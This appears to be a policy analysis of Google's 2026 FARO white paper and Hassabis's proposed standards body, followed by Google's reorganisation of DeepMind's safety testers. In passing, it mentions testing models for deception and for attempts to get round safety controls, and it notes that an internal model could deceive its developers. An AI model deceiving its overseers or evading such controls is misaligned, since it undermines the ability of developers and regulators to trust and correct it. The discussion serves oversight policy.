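Two months after Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon, Global Affairs and Hassabis each asked the US government to supervise a new regulator for frontier models. Walker published Google's version on 25 June 2026, and Hassabis published his on 14 July. This was a change of position for Global Affairs. Google had opposed a dedicated AI regulator in 2023, and in 2025 it had told the White House that governments should generally not put checkpoints on model development. Hassabis had once wanted worldwide institutions, but by the G7 summit in June he was asking for an American body as a first step. The two plans are very similar and differ mainly in how much power the regulator would have over a company like Google.

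### How a FARO would work

The first part of Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper for federal policymakers, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google did not specify how many of each. The FARO could pay market salaries to attract AI specialists, and its staff could hold security clearances to work with classified information about particular dangers.

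Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model would count as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Google considers this a poor measure because it includes some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. The FARO or NIST would therefore quickly replace it with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

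The FARO would begin by checking developers' procedures, because nobody has yet agreed on the scores a model must reach to count as safe. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, which would set graded risk thresholds with a precaution for each and cover security for unreleased model weights, a plan for serious incidents, and internal oversight. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed this framework and had applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. An outside audit firm would check once a year whether the developer had followed the framework.

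Such an audit would be narrow. If a company's framework promises a test of whether a model can help make a bioweapon, a procedural auditor would check whether staff ran the test and acted on the result, but not whether the test was hard enough. That judgment would come later, when the FARO had adopted technical standards and companies "could be required" to submit the models themselves for audit.

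Google also wanted three protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report was final, and the final report would go to the FARO in confidence. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a laboratory's weak points would help thieves. But the public would not learn that a company had failed, and the FARO might receive a report that already described the problem as being fixed.

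Google did not make clear how much of this would be compulsory. It compared the FARO to organisations that write and enforce binding rules, and wanted it to have the power to enforce safety measures. Yet Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as "voluntary", and the white paper says companies "could" hire auditors until national benchmarks exist. The most natural reading is that membership and attestation would be compulsory from the start, but audits would not. Google did not propose a penalty for companies that refused to join or attested falsely, or give the FARO an explicit power to stop a release.

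In the first stage, Google was mostly offering to do what it already did. DeepMind already publishes the Frontier Safety Framework and reports on how Gemini performs against it, and Google noted that most frontier laboratories have something similar. The main effect would be to hold every competitor to the same minimum, which would improve safety if some competitor would otherwise do less.

### What FINRA does

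Google listed several American bodies as models, including FINRA, stock exchanges, state bar associations and the corporation that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. The white paper also links to a fuller argument for copying FINRA, an April Lawfare article titled *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). The article explains how FINRA works and adapts its model to AI.

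The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has governed financial markets through self-regulatory organisations since 1934. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes its own rules, subject to the SEC's approval. Minor changes take effect at once, but the public has 60 days to comment and the SEC can reverse them in that time. A full rewrite of a rule goes through public comment first and often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

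Thomas argued that AI companies need this arrangement because a company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers to competitors that don't. If every developer had to join and follow the same rules, none would lose customers by being careful. A federal law could also let rivals agree on standards without breaking antitrust law, and rules that can change within weeks would keep up with the models better than legislation.

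Google's outline lacks penalties, an independent board majority and public comment on new rules, all of which help make FINRA effective. Some of the other organisations Google uses as models are weaker still. The American Medical Association, for example, is a voluntary association, and it is state boards that license doctors and can stop them from practising. A FARO that resembled the medical association could do little more than publish advice, whereas one that resembled FINRA could keep a company out of the market.

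### The two texts compared

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis also used FINRA as his model but called the regulator a Standards Body. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he asked for an independent majority on the board, a demand that is not in the essay. He envisioned winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, serving alongside industry, government and open-source representatives.

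| Point | White paper, 25 June | Essay, 14 July | Which text has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Private regulator under federal supervision | Self-regulatory organisation or public-private partnership under federal supervision | Both |
| Money | From industry | Mostly from industry | Both |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent majority in neither; Hassabis told Axios |
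| Models covered | 10^26 operations at first, then dangerous abilities | Models above benchmark thresholds, whether open or closed, American or foreign | Both; only the essay names open and foreign models |
| Step before release | Company attests that it followed its own framework | Company shares the model up to 30 days ahead, voluntarily at first | Attestation in the white paper only; 30-day sharing in the essay only |
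| Required pass for the US market | No | Yes, once the tests have proved effective | Essay only |
| Annual audits with confidential reports | Yes | No | White paper only |
| Tests for deception | No | Yes | Essay only |
| Coordinated slowdown | No | Possible | Essay only |
| Effect abroad | Partner countries automatically accept models that the FARO has verified | Starting point for shared international standards | Automatic acceptance in the white paper only |
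| State laws | Federal government should lead on national security | No position | White paper only |
| AI below the frontier | Separate policies, mostly built on existing law | Exempt | Both keep it out of the new body; detailed policies in the white paper only |

Hassabis's essay is more demanding than Google's proposal on most of the points where they differ, though it starts more gently. Hassabis would have let companies choose at first whether to share their models, whereas Google would apparently have made them attest from the beginning. But an attestation is a company's statement about itself, while Hassabis's plan would have outsiders test the model. Google did accept some outside testing, since it wanted federal agencies to get early access to models with new abilities in sensitive areas, as a June executive order had already proposed. It kept that testing separate from the FARO.

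The requirement to pass would matter most to Google, because a body it did not control could block Gemini's release in the United States if the model failed. The closest equivalent in the white paper is the later stage of compulsory audits, but Google described no consequence for failing them. Hassabis also wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models on the questions beforehand.

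The two texts also cover different dangers. Google's tests would cover harm that people might do with a model, such as attacking a computer network. Hassabis added harm from the model itself, and proposed tests for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety controls. He also wanted models to write out their reasoning in a form that people can read. Google's Frontier Safety Framework already covers deceptive alignment, so Google cannot have left deception out for lack of expertise. Under the white paper, an auditor could check whether Google had followed its own rules on deception, but it is not clear that the FARO would have to require such rules from anyone else.

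Hassabis said in a single clause that the body could go as far as coordinating a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories "if deemed necessary". He did not explain who would make that judgement or whether a laboratory could refuse. The idea may be possible only with a legal form like FINRA's, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products would ordinarily invite an antitrust case. The clause is hard to reconcile with his remark at Davos in January that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed. A slowdown is milder than a pause, and in July American companies may have been far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead, but Hassabis did not repeat the condition or explain why he had dropped it.

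In the white paper, Google demands automatic recognition abroad, developing its 2025 idea of "test once, run everywhere". In its first years, however, the FARO would verify procedures rather than examine models. A foreign government that accepted a model on that basis would be relying largely on the developer's word that it had followed its own rules. Automatic recognition would make more sense after the FARO began to examine models, but Google's proposal does not delay it until then.

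Google was more conciliatory on state laws than in March 2025, when it asked the administration to support a law pre-empting them. This time it wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, and mentioned that it had supported state bills requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. This wording is compatible with pre-emption but is not a request for it.

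### Who led

Hassabis probably did not simply follow Global Affairs, although its white paper came out on 25 June and his essay in mid-July. He had already called for an American standards body at the G7 lunch on 17 June. According to Axios, he had also spent months quietly briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials before he published the essay. The account seems to rest largely on Hassabis himself and gives no date for the first briefing, but months before the essay would be well before the white paper.

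Google wrote that the FARO proposal drew on others' ideas and on DeepMind's governance work, including what the lab had learned from applying the Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind's influence is clearest in the list of what each company's framework should contain, which reads like a general description of DeepMind's own framework.

The regulator's design owes more to Thomas, a Harvard law student who wanted a board that balanced independent directors focused on safety with industry representatives who cared about speed. Google proposed the same mixture, to balance safety and security against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". Both texts present the body as a way to address coordination problems and the gap between what companies and regulators know, and both mention market salaries. Google's drafters very probably worked from Thomas's article, but they did not follow it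 everywhere. Thomas wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency and to turn the industry's Frontier Model Forum into the regulator, whereas Google would only have used the forum's guidelines as one source of rules.

Other passages seem to come from Walker's staff. The white paper repeats Walker's 2024 line that AI is too important not to regulate. It also restores his provision for letting website owners opt out of AI training, which Google had omitted from its 2025 response. As in 2025, it covers subjects across the company's interests, from copyright to permits for power lines. Global Affairs therefore most likely assembled the text, with DeepMind supplying material on safety frameworks.

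Hassabis's essay is much more clearly his own. Axios called it a "personal manifesto". He published it on his own Substack and signed it as head of Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company. He mentioned neither the FARO nor the white paper, which had come out less than three weeks before. If Global Affairs had drafted the essay to support the company's plan, it would surely have used the company's name for the regulator. DeepMind's policy staff may have helped with the text, and Global Affairs almost certainly knew about the months of talks with the administration, but that doesn't mean it approved every proposal in them.

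Walker also mentioned neither Hassabis nor DeepMind two weeks later, in an interview with Kevin Frazier for the *Scaling Laws* podcast. When Frazier asked why anyone should take this proposal more seriously than Google's earlier ones, Walker replied that it was time to break the stalemate between heavy regulation and none, and offered a "light-touch regulation that's still pro-innovation". He said the design came from American institutions such as FINRA, but did not say who at Google had thought of applying it to AI.

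Frazier also asked Walker twice about stopping AI development. The interview followed an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, after which some people in Washington were talking about kill switches. When Frazier asked why Google would not go that far, Walker answered that the FARO would complement testing by classified agencies and the national laboratories, and that a lighter approach would keep American models ahead. When Frazier asked again at the end, Walker said the goal was to build safe models and never reach a "break glass" moment. He did not mention Hassabis's coordinated slowdown, an obvious middle course between a kill switch and doing nothing. Walker did not contradict Hassabis, since a slowdown is not a kill switch, but his answers make it unlikely that the slowdown was a company position by the end of July.

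The two men were closer on international reach. Frazier asked whether other countries would trust a system so rooted in the United States, and whether an international scheme should come first. Walker preferred to pursue both at once. The leading laboratories, most of them American, would agree on standards and then expand from that core, drawing on existing international standards organisations. He also welcomed the administration's plans to talk to China. Hassabis also hoped that an American start would lead to a global consensus. He described the aim as managing the most serious risks, while Walker spoke of a "standard of excellence" that others could adopt.

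Most likely, both offices were working on the same idea by the spring. Hassabis took it to governments and other laboratories, and Global Affairs made a milder version company policy. The alarm in Washington that June gave them a common motive. The government had frozen Anthropic's strongest models with an export-control order, and OpenAI had restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call". Whatever its views on safety, a company that expected to release a powerful model would want to know the rules in advance.

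It is unknown who removed the required pass and the slowdown, or whether anyone did, but nobody stopped Hassabis from publishing them. Global Affairs may have struck them from a draft that DeepMind wanted, or Hassabis may never have offered them to the company. He may also have thought that an essay under his own name was the right place for proposals Google was not ready to make.

### Capture by the industry or the White House

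The most common objection is that AI companies would come to control their own regulator. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that they would fund the FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He is particularly worried by Google's concern for speed to market, because a regulator must be able to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete, and that becomes harder if delay appears to help China. He wants a public-interest majority on the board, funding that is required by law and administered independently, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the FARO and the companies.

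Thomas had already answered part of this in April. He argued that every form of regulation risks capture, and that AI companies already influence policy through lobbying that nobody sees. A formal body, he said, would at least give the government and outsiders a recognised part in the process. He also thought large companies would gain little by writing rules to keep out small ones, since a frontier model already costs billions in computing. But he conceded that an AI regulator might have only a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical brokerage firm, so he called for strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency willing to intervene.

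Thomas's answer works for the body he designed, but less well for Google's. The white paper includes no protection for whistleblowers, no independent majority and no role for the public in making rules. When Frazier suggested that critics might see the plan as an attempt by large companies to keep out competition, Walker called this the right set of questions and said the designers should learn from earlier bodies about boards and incentives, but he did not propose a particular safeguard. Hassabis's independent majority would answer more of this objection, though independent experts may still depend on the industry for research money or their next job.

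In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) objected to the whole approach, arguing from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Google and Hassabis could reply that both their plans include a federal supervisor. That would answer the objection only if the supervisor had enough expertise of its own to notice when the private body was being lenient.

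In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Gadinis worried more about who would supervise the new body than about the industry. The Supreme Court had ruled in June, in Trump v. Slaughter, that the president controls almost every federal agency, so the president could fire at will whoever supervised it. Gadinis wanted the AI industry to copy accounting instead. A professional club began writing international accounting standards in 1973. In 2001 the board that writes them separated from the industry, and its members became full-time and gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

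This would protect the standards from a president who wanted to punish one laboratory or excuse another. However, by Gadinis's own account, the accounting club changed only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. AI companies are no more likely than accountants to give up control unless someone with government power insists on independence.

### Models that stay inside the company

Several people who study the dangers of advanced AI replied to Hassabis that his tests would come too late. Eli Tyre asked whether a company could escape them by never releasing a model and using it only to develop more powerful ones. Aaron Scher thought much of the risk lay in this internal use. A model that can do AI research is valuable to its owner before release, and it can also cause harm before then if it deceives its developers or someone steals it.

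The objection applies to both plans, though neither ignores internal models completely. Under the white paper, a company that had developed a frontier model would join the FARO even if it had not released one. Its framework would have to protect unreleased weights and provide for internal oversight, and an auditor could check both. Hassabis would have encouraged laboratories, but not required them, to vet key staff and keep strong internal security. But the attestation in Google's plan and the test in Hassabis's are both tied to release. The coordinated slowdown would affect a laboratory's internal work more than anything else in the two texts, because it concerns development itself.

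Scher doubted that the proposed body could order, verify and enforce such a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, complained more broadly that Hassabis had a plan for finding out whether models are dangerous but not for what to do if they are. That is a little unfair, since a model that failed the eventual compulsory test could not be sold, though its developer could still use it internally. Neither Google nor Hassabis is known to have answered this last objection, much of which they could have met by moving the test to the end of training. The Paris Call went further than either plan on this point, because its shutdown promise covers training and internal use.

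### Everyday AI

Google gave the FARO no role in what it called widely deployed AI, such as chatbots and tools for employers. It wanted governments to apply existing laws to these products, and amend those laws where necessary, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. In Frazier's interview, Walker argued that keeping children safe, preparing people for new kinds of work and expanding the electricity grid are different problems with existing bodies of law, which governments can update without a new regime.

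The lighter treatment would still include new duties. Google supported federal rules requiring chatbots to remind children that they are not talking to a person, filter out sexual and romantic content, and direct users who mention self-harm to crisis services. It also favoured banning game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use by children, and wanted a law requiring generative AI services to mark their output with watermarks and tamper-resistant records of origin. Google sells such services and would have to comply, but it also developed SynthID, the watermark that the white paper gives as an example.

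Gondwe thought the division was the most important part of the plan, because it classifies some harms for lawmakers as exceptional and others as routine. Existing law usually requires a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible, and many effects of AI have none of these. A local newspaper may lose readers because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting, even though no one has clearly copied an article. A manager's software may rank applicants, set shifts and recommend dismissals, and each decision may be too small to challenge. He also doubted that a right to opt out of AI training would help a freelance journalist who did not know that a company had used their work.

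Walker's case for separate treatment is reasonable. Experts in biological weapons have no special knowledge of child development, and a single body responsible for both would probably do one of them badly. But this supports having a different regulator and doesn't show that existing law is strong enough. Gondwe's examples would need their own remedies, such as a right to appeal against automated decisions, which Google could have proposed without making the FARO responsible for them.

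The line between the two categories is also less clear than Google made it appear. Some passages divide models by ability, with lighter rules for those "below the frontier", while others divide harms into national security and consumer protection. A chatbot that runs on a frontier model belongs in both categories. Google presumably meant both sets of rules to apply to it, because otherwise the most capable chatbots would escape the rules protecting children. Hassabis left the question aside by exempting all non-frontier models from the body he proposed and proposing nothing for everyday products.

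### What Washington did with the idea

The administration took up a similar plan within days of Hassabis's essay. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The proposal was meant to satisfy banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that wanted consistent treatment. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator or which tests it would run.

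The report compared the administration's proposal with Hassabis's essay and did not mention Google's white paper. Hassabis was due in Washington the following week to lobby for his plan, which the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI and Elon Musk had praised. So although Google had published first, Hassabis became the public face of the idea. Walker's office normally lobbies Washington, but Hassabis could win over rival companies, which Google's chief lobbyist probably could not.

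Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a government agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. His proposal differed from Hassabis's plan mainly in who should hold the authority. In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, and that its value would depend on design choices officials were then making.

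Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He was also resisting calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up, Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* for the Associated Press. His resistance was a particular problem for Hassabis's slowdown, since a federally supervised body could hardly coordinate one against the president's wishes.

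Gadinis wrote in mid-September that the Treasury still wanted a FINRA for AI, which under the plan by then would report to a Treasury official. The same month, Bessent said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI laboratories (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Fortune). A required test makes liability a practical question, because a company whose model passed could argue in court that it had met the official standard. Neither Google nor Hassabis asked for protection from liability in June or July, although in 2025 Google had wanted developers not to be liable for customers' misuse.

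Congress took a different route. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* describes as a bill for federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. It would place duties on three groups of companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill:

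- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A large developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to keep a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. About five companies would qualify, and Google would almost certainly be one of them.

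Much of this matches the first stage of Google's plan, including the training threshold and the annual audit. The main difference is that a FARO would be a single body with industry representatives on its board, whereas the bill would license many independent verifiers. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, welcomed this as a free market that would attract former AI engineers and insurance experts. But verifiers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, so it matters a lot who licenses them. According to LawAI, an earlier House draft gave that job, with $100 million a year, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Thomas had argued against similar schemes, saying that a government would have to repeat the verifiers' tests to know whether they were any good.

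The bill would also override some state laws on developing frontier models, though states could still regulate how people use them. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, considered the bill an improvement on the earlier draft but criticised it for overriding these state laws and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

By early December 2026, neither the president nor Congress was known to have created a regulator of the kind that Google or Hassabis proposed. Hassabis had told Axios in July that he hoped to see one operating before the end of the year. Google is not known to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act or any other bill that would set up a FARO, although the white paper mentions its support for several federal bills on training workers. Endorsing a FARO bill would have committed Global Affairs to that bill's penalties, supervisor and balance on the board, which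 the white paper left open.

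## The reorganisation of August and September 2026

Three weeks after publishing his plan for a regulator, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. A month later Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people who test models for serious risks, into the division that lobbies on AI. Hassabis's change of role was mostly about Gemini's commercial troubles. The team's move got less attention but probably matters more for policy, because it affects who produces Google's evidence about the dangers of its models.

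### Hassabis's new role

On 5 August Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over operations, reporting to Pichai, but nobody took over Hassabis's title of chief executive.

Google was under pressure to release better models. Its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three deadlines, and one of Gemini's leaders had left for OpenAI in June (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). The laboratory's leaders had also been split between two continents since the 2023 merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated researchers in both places, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Straits Times, *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Kavukcuoglu had already moved to Google's headquarters in California, while Hassabis stayed in London.

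Kavukcuoglu had been doing much of the job for some time. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, Reuters, 2026) reported that he had overseen model development for more than a year, and that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting it in 2023. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) cited a person familiar with the company as saying that Kavukcuoglu had also been more formally involved in recent releases.

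Hassabis may well have wanted the change. 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese account of another Bloomberg report, cites people who said that he wanted to spend more time on the wider effects of AGI, including leading work on future rules for AI. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role. But Cai recalled earlier Reuters reporting that Hassabis had worked against some projects that could have earned Alphabet money, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Whether he chose the new job matters for policy because he could then have negotiated its terms, but he would depend more on Pichai's goodwill if Pichai had eased him out.

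The title of chair probably gives Hassabis less power than it suggests. A company's chair normally leads the board that appoints and dismisses the chief executive, but Google DeepMind is a division with no known board of its own, and its new head answers to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that he would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders. His second title, chief scientist of Alphabet, may matter more to governments. It is a post in the parent company, so a minister could reasonably assume that he speaks for more than Google DeepMind.

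Hassabis will spend only part of his free time on advocacy. He also told staff that he would be "leaning into" his role at the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, and called human health the most important application of AI.

Hassabis has also lost a practical way to support his own proposals. In his July essay he asked companies to share new models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. While he ran the laboratory, he could have tried to make DeepMind the first to do something similar, within whatever limits Pichai set. Now he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main focus was the Gemini roadmap and that they must work with "absolute intention and velocity". He also wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. Both statements are typical of a new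 manager's first memo, but a laboratory head whose product is late has less reason than Hassabis to volunteer for a delay.

Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, may be a bigger obstacle. He holds no executive title but is deeply involved in Gemini. One of Cai's sources said that Brin had used his standing to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis had suggested in July would most obviously restrain this kind of internal development. If the source is right, the reorganisation reduced Hassabis's authority over resources while Brin, who has different priorities, was gaining influence over them.

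### The responsibility team's move

On 6 August Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole laboratory that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to Google's corporate reporting structure, according to two of Cai's sources. Three weeks later Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that the responsibility team would join Global Affairs in early September. "Nontechnical" doesn't seem to fit that team, because its members build tests for weapons risks. Google may have decided on their move separately, or it may class their work as policy and compliance instead of research.

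The team mainly tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and studies how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)*, a job advert online in May 2025, gives some idea of the CBRN work. The engineer would build and maintain tests of whether a model could contribute to such threats, develop measures to reduce the danger, and look after the software that runs both. The advert described this work as crucial for the people who decide whether a release is safe.

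In July, Helen King, the laboratory's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that if a model were reaching one of the Frontier Safety Framework's critical levels without adequate precautions, "then we would not be launching" (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She said no model had yet reached that point, citing tests that Google runs throughout development. The promise therefore depends on testers seeing models well before they are finished.

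Staff objected to the transfer for this reason, among others. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they feared they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and so might not know which research questions to ask. They also expected their research to become less independent and dangers to become harder to spot. Some asked to move to research teams staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Woo's report, says staff had raised their concerns directly with managers.

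The worry about access is the more concrete of the two. Testers in another division can still run a standard set of questions on a finished model. But the framework's early warning tests are supposed to catch a dangerous ability before the model fully has it, so testers need to know how fast the model is improving and what new skills its developers are training into it. They may also need versions without safety training, because refusals can hide a model's abilities. Testers and developers don't need the same boss for this, but developers do need to keep sharing early versions with colleagues who are no longer in their organisation, while under pressure to hurry.

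Independence is harder to judge, since the team was never independent of Google. Inside DeepMind, it worked for the laboratory whose models it tested, and that laboratory wanted to release them. Banks usually keep risk managers out of the trading desk's chain of command to avoid this kind of conflict. Testers who answer to Walker could likewise find it easier to report bad news about a delayed model than testers who answer to Kavukcuoglu. But this separation helps only if the testers keep their access and can make someone act on their findings. Walker's division also has its own interests in the results.

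Some of the staff may have had ordinary career reasons to object, because a research laboratory offers scientific colleagues and prestige that a government affairs department does not. They could still be right about access. The refused transfers suggest that Google wanted to keep the team together, or at least did not want its members to choose individually whether to go.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety work. It told the Wall Street Journal that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The aim is reasonable, because a company with several groups testing for similar problems can easily leave gaps between them. The published part of the statement does not address the complaint about seeing models in development.

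### Earlier moves

Google had given almost the opposite reason for a similar reorganisation two years before.

| Date | Staff | From | To | Google's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Most of the Responsible Innovation team of about 30 | Office of Compliance and Integrity, in Global Affairs | Trust and Safety, also in Global Affairs | The work would continue in a stronger form |
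| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds its models |
| September 2026 | AI responsibility team of about 90 | Google DeepMind | Global Affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

The Responsible Innovation team reviewed Google's projects against the AI Principles. In January 2024 Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that some employees wondered whether Google could live up to its promise to develop AI responsibly. They were worried about the team being broken up, not about its place in Walker's Global Affairs division, where it had been all along. So safety reviewers had worked under Walker before, and it is not obvious that this weakened them. But they were reviewing projects against written principles, which can be done from documents almost anywhere in the company. Testing an unfinished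 model for weapons knowledge depends much more on its developers' cooperation.

In April 2024 Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also wrote that other responsibility teams, probably including the people from Responsible Innovation, had recently joined the central Trust and Safety group. He wanted to improve how the Responsible AI teams worked at "crucial points in the development cycle". Google had good reason to want that. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* noted that the company had just paused Gemini's image generator for producing historically inaccurate pictures of people.

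Pichai's reasoning in 2024 is the best argument against what Google did in 2026. If reviewers did better work near the models then, Google needed to explain why moving them away would not harm their work now. Testing methods may have matured enough that the people who run them no longer need to be close to the developers, or DeepMind may have built up other safety teams that could work closely with them. Google may also reorganise its safety staff whenever it reorganises everything else, and find the reason afterwards. This last explanation is fairly plausible, because each of the three moves came during a wider restructuring or a change of leadership.

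### The safety teams that stayed

DeepMind kept some of its safety researchers. The refused transfer requests show that some research groups were staying, although the accounts of Woo's report do not name them.

The AI Safety and Alignment organisation is the most likely to have stayed. DeepMind formed it in early 2024 under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor. According to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, it included a new team for AGI safety alongside an older one called Scalable Alignment. The organisation researches how to make models behave as intended, which would be very hard to do outside the laboratory.

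A second group, Frontier Safety Mitigation, overlaps with the team that moved. Around June 2026, DeepMind advertised for someone to join this group and protect launches against misuse in cyberattacks, CBRN and explosive weapons, and harmful manipulation. The recruit would build tests, try to break the models' defences, and design protections inside the model and around it. If the group stayed in DeepMind, the laboratory kept people who could test for the same weapons risks during development, and the loss of access would be less serious than the departing staff feared. The advert predates the reorganisation, so it doesn't show whether the group stayed.

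Such a division of labour might work well, because a team near the developers could find and fix problems early and another outside the laboratory could check the result. But two teams with similar tasks can also disagree, and then the decision may depend on which one the people approving a release listen to. The published descriptions of the laboratory's councils and its Launch Review forum all predate the move.

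### Evidence and lobbying in one division

Since September, Walker has been responsible both for a large part of Google's evidence on AI risks and for what Google asks governments to do about them. The effect on policy is uncertain.

The reorganisation could make Google's lobbying better informed. Google's March 2025 response to the White House omitted the Frontier Safety Framework. Such omissions should be less likely when 90 specialists in AI risk work in the same division as the people who write the filings. Officials who meet Google's lobbyists could also get answers from someone who has run the tests. The studies of chatbot users are directly relevant to the rules for children that Google proposed in June.

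The division's policy aims could bias what it looks for and how it describes what it finds. If a test showed that a new Gemini model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the result would support Hassabis's view that models should eventually have to pass an outside test before sale, and it would make Walker's case for "light-touch regulation" harder to argue. Without falsifying anything, a manager could ask for another round of checks before telling officials, or fund tests that are more likely to reassure them.

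The user studies create a further conflict because Walker also oversees Google's lawyers. Research showing that a chatbot harms some of its users could become evidence against the company in court, which gives lawyers a reason to be careful about which studies staff begin and what they write down. There is no evidence that lawyers have intervened in this way at Google. The same lawyers could have raised the same concerns when the team was in DeepMind, but they now have more direct access to the person who sets its budget.

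Outside testing limits the first danger better than the second. Britain's AI Security Institute tests Google's models, and a government with its own results on weapons or cyberattacks could notice if the company's account was too optimistic. Outsiders are less able to check research on users, because much of it depends on conversation records that only the company holds.

Google's plan for a regulator would make the arrangement more important. Google's attestations to the FARO would presumably rest largely on the responsibility team's tests. Walker's division would then have proposed the regulator, lobbied over its rules and supplied the results the regulator used to judge Google. This is not improper in itself, since companies in other regulated industries often have one department that deals with the regulator and gathers the evidence for it. But it strengthens the case for having auditors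 examine the models as well as the paperwork, a step Google put off to a later stage.

### Whether DeepMind lost influence

Many people close to the laboratory saw the August changes as a loss. Cai called them "a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy", which Google had been reducing since it bought the company. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. One called this a small step in a long trend, and another said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for a while. According to OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*, a dozen people familiar with the company described to the Financial Times a "fundamental reordering" of its AI leadership in favour of California.

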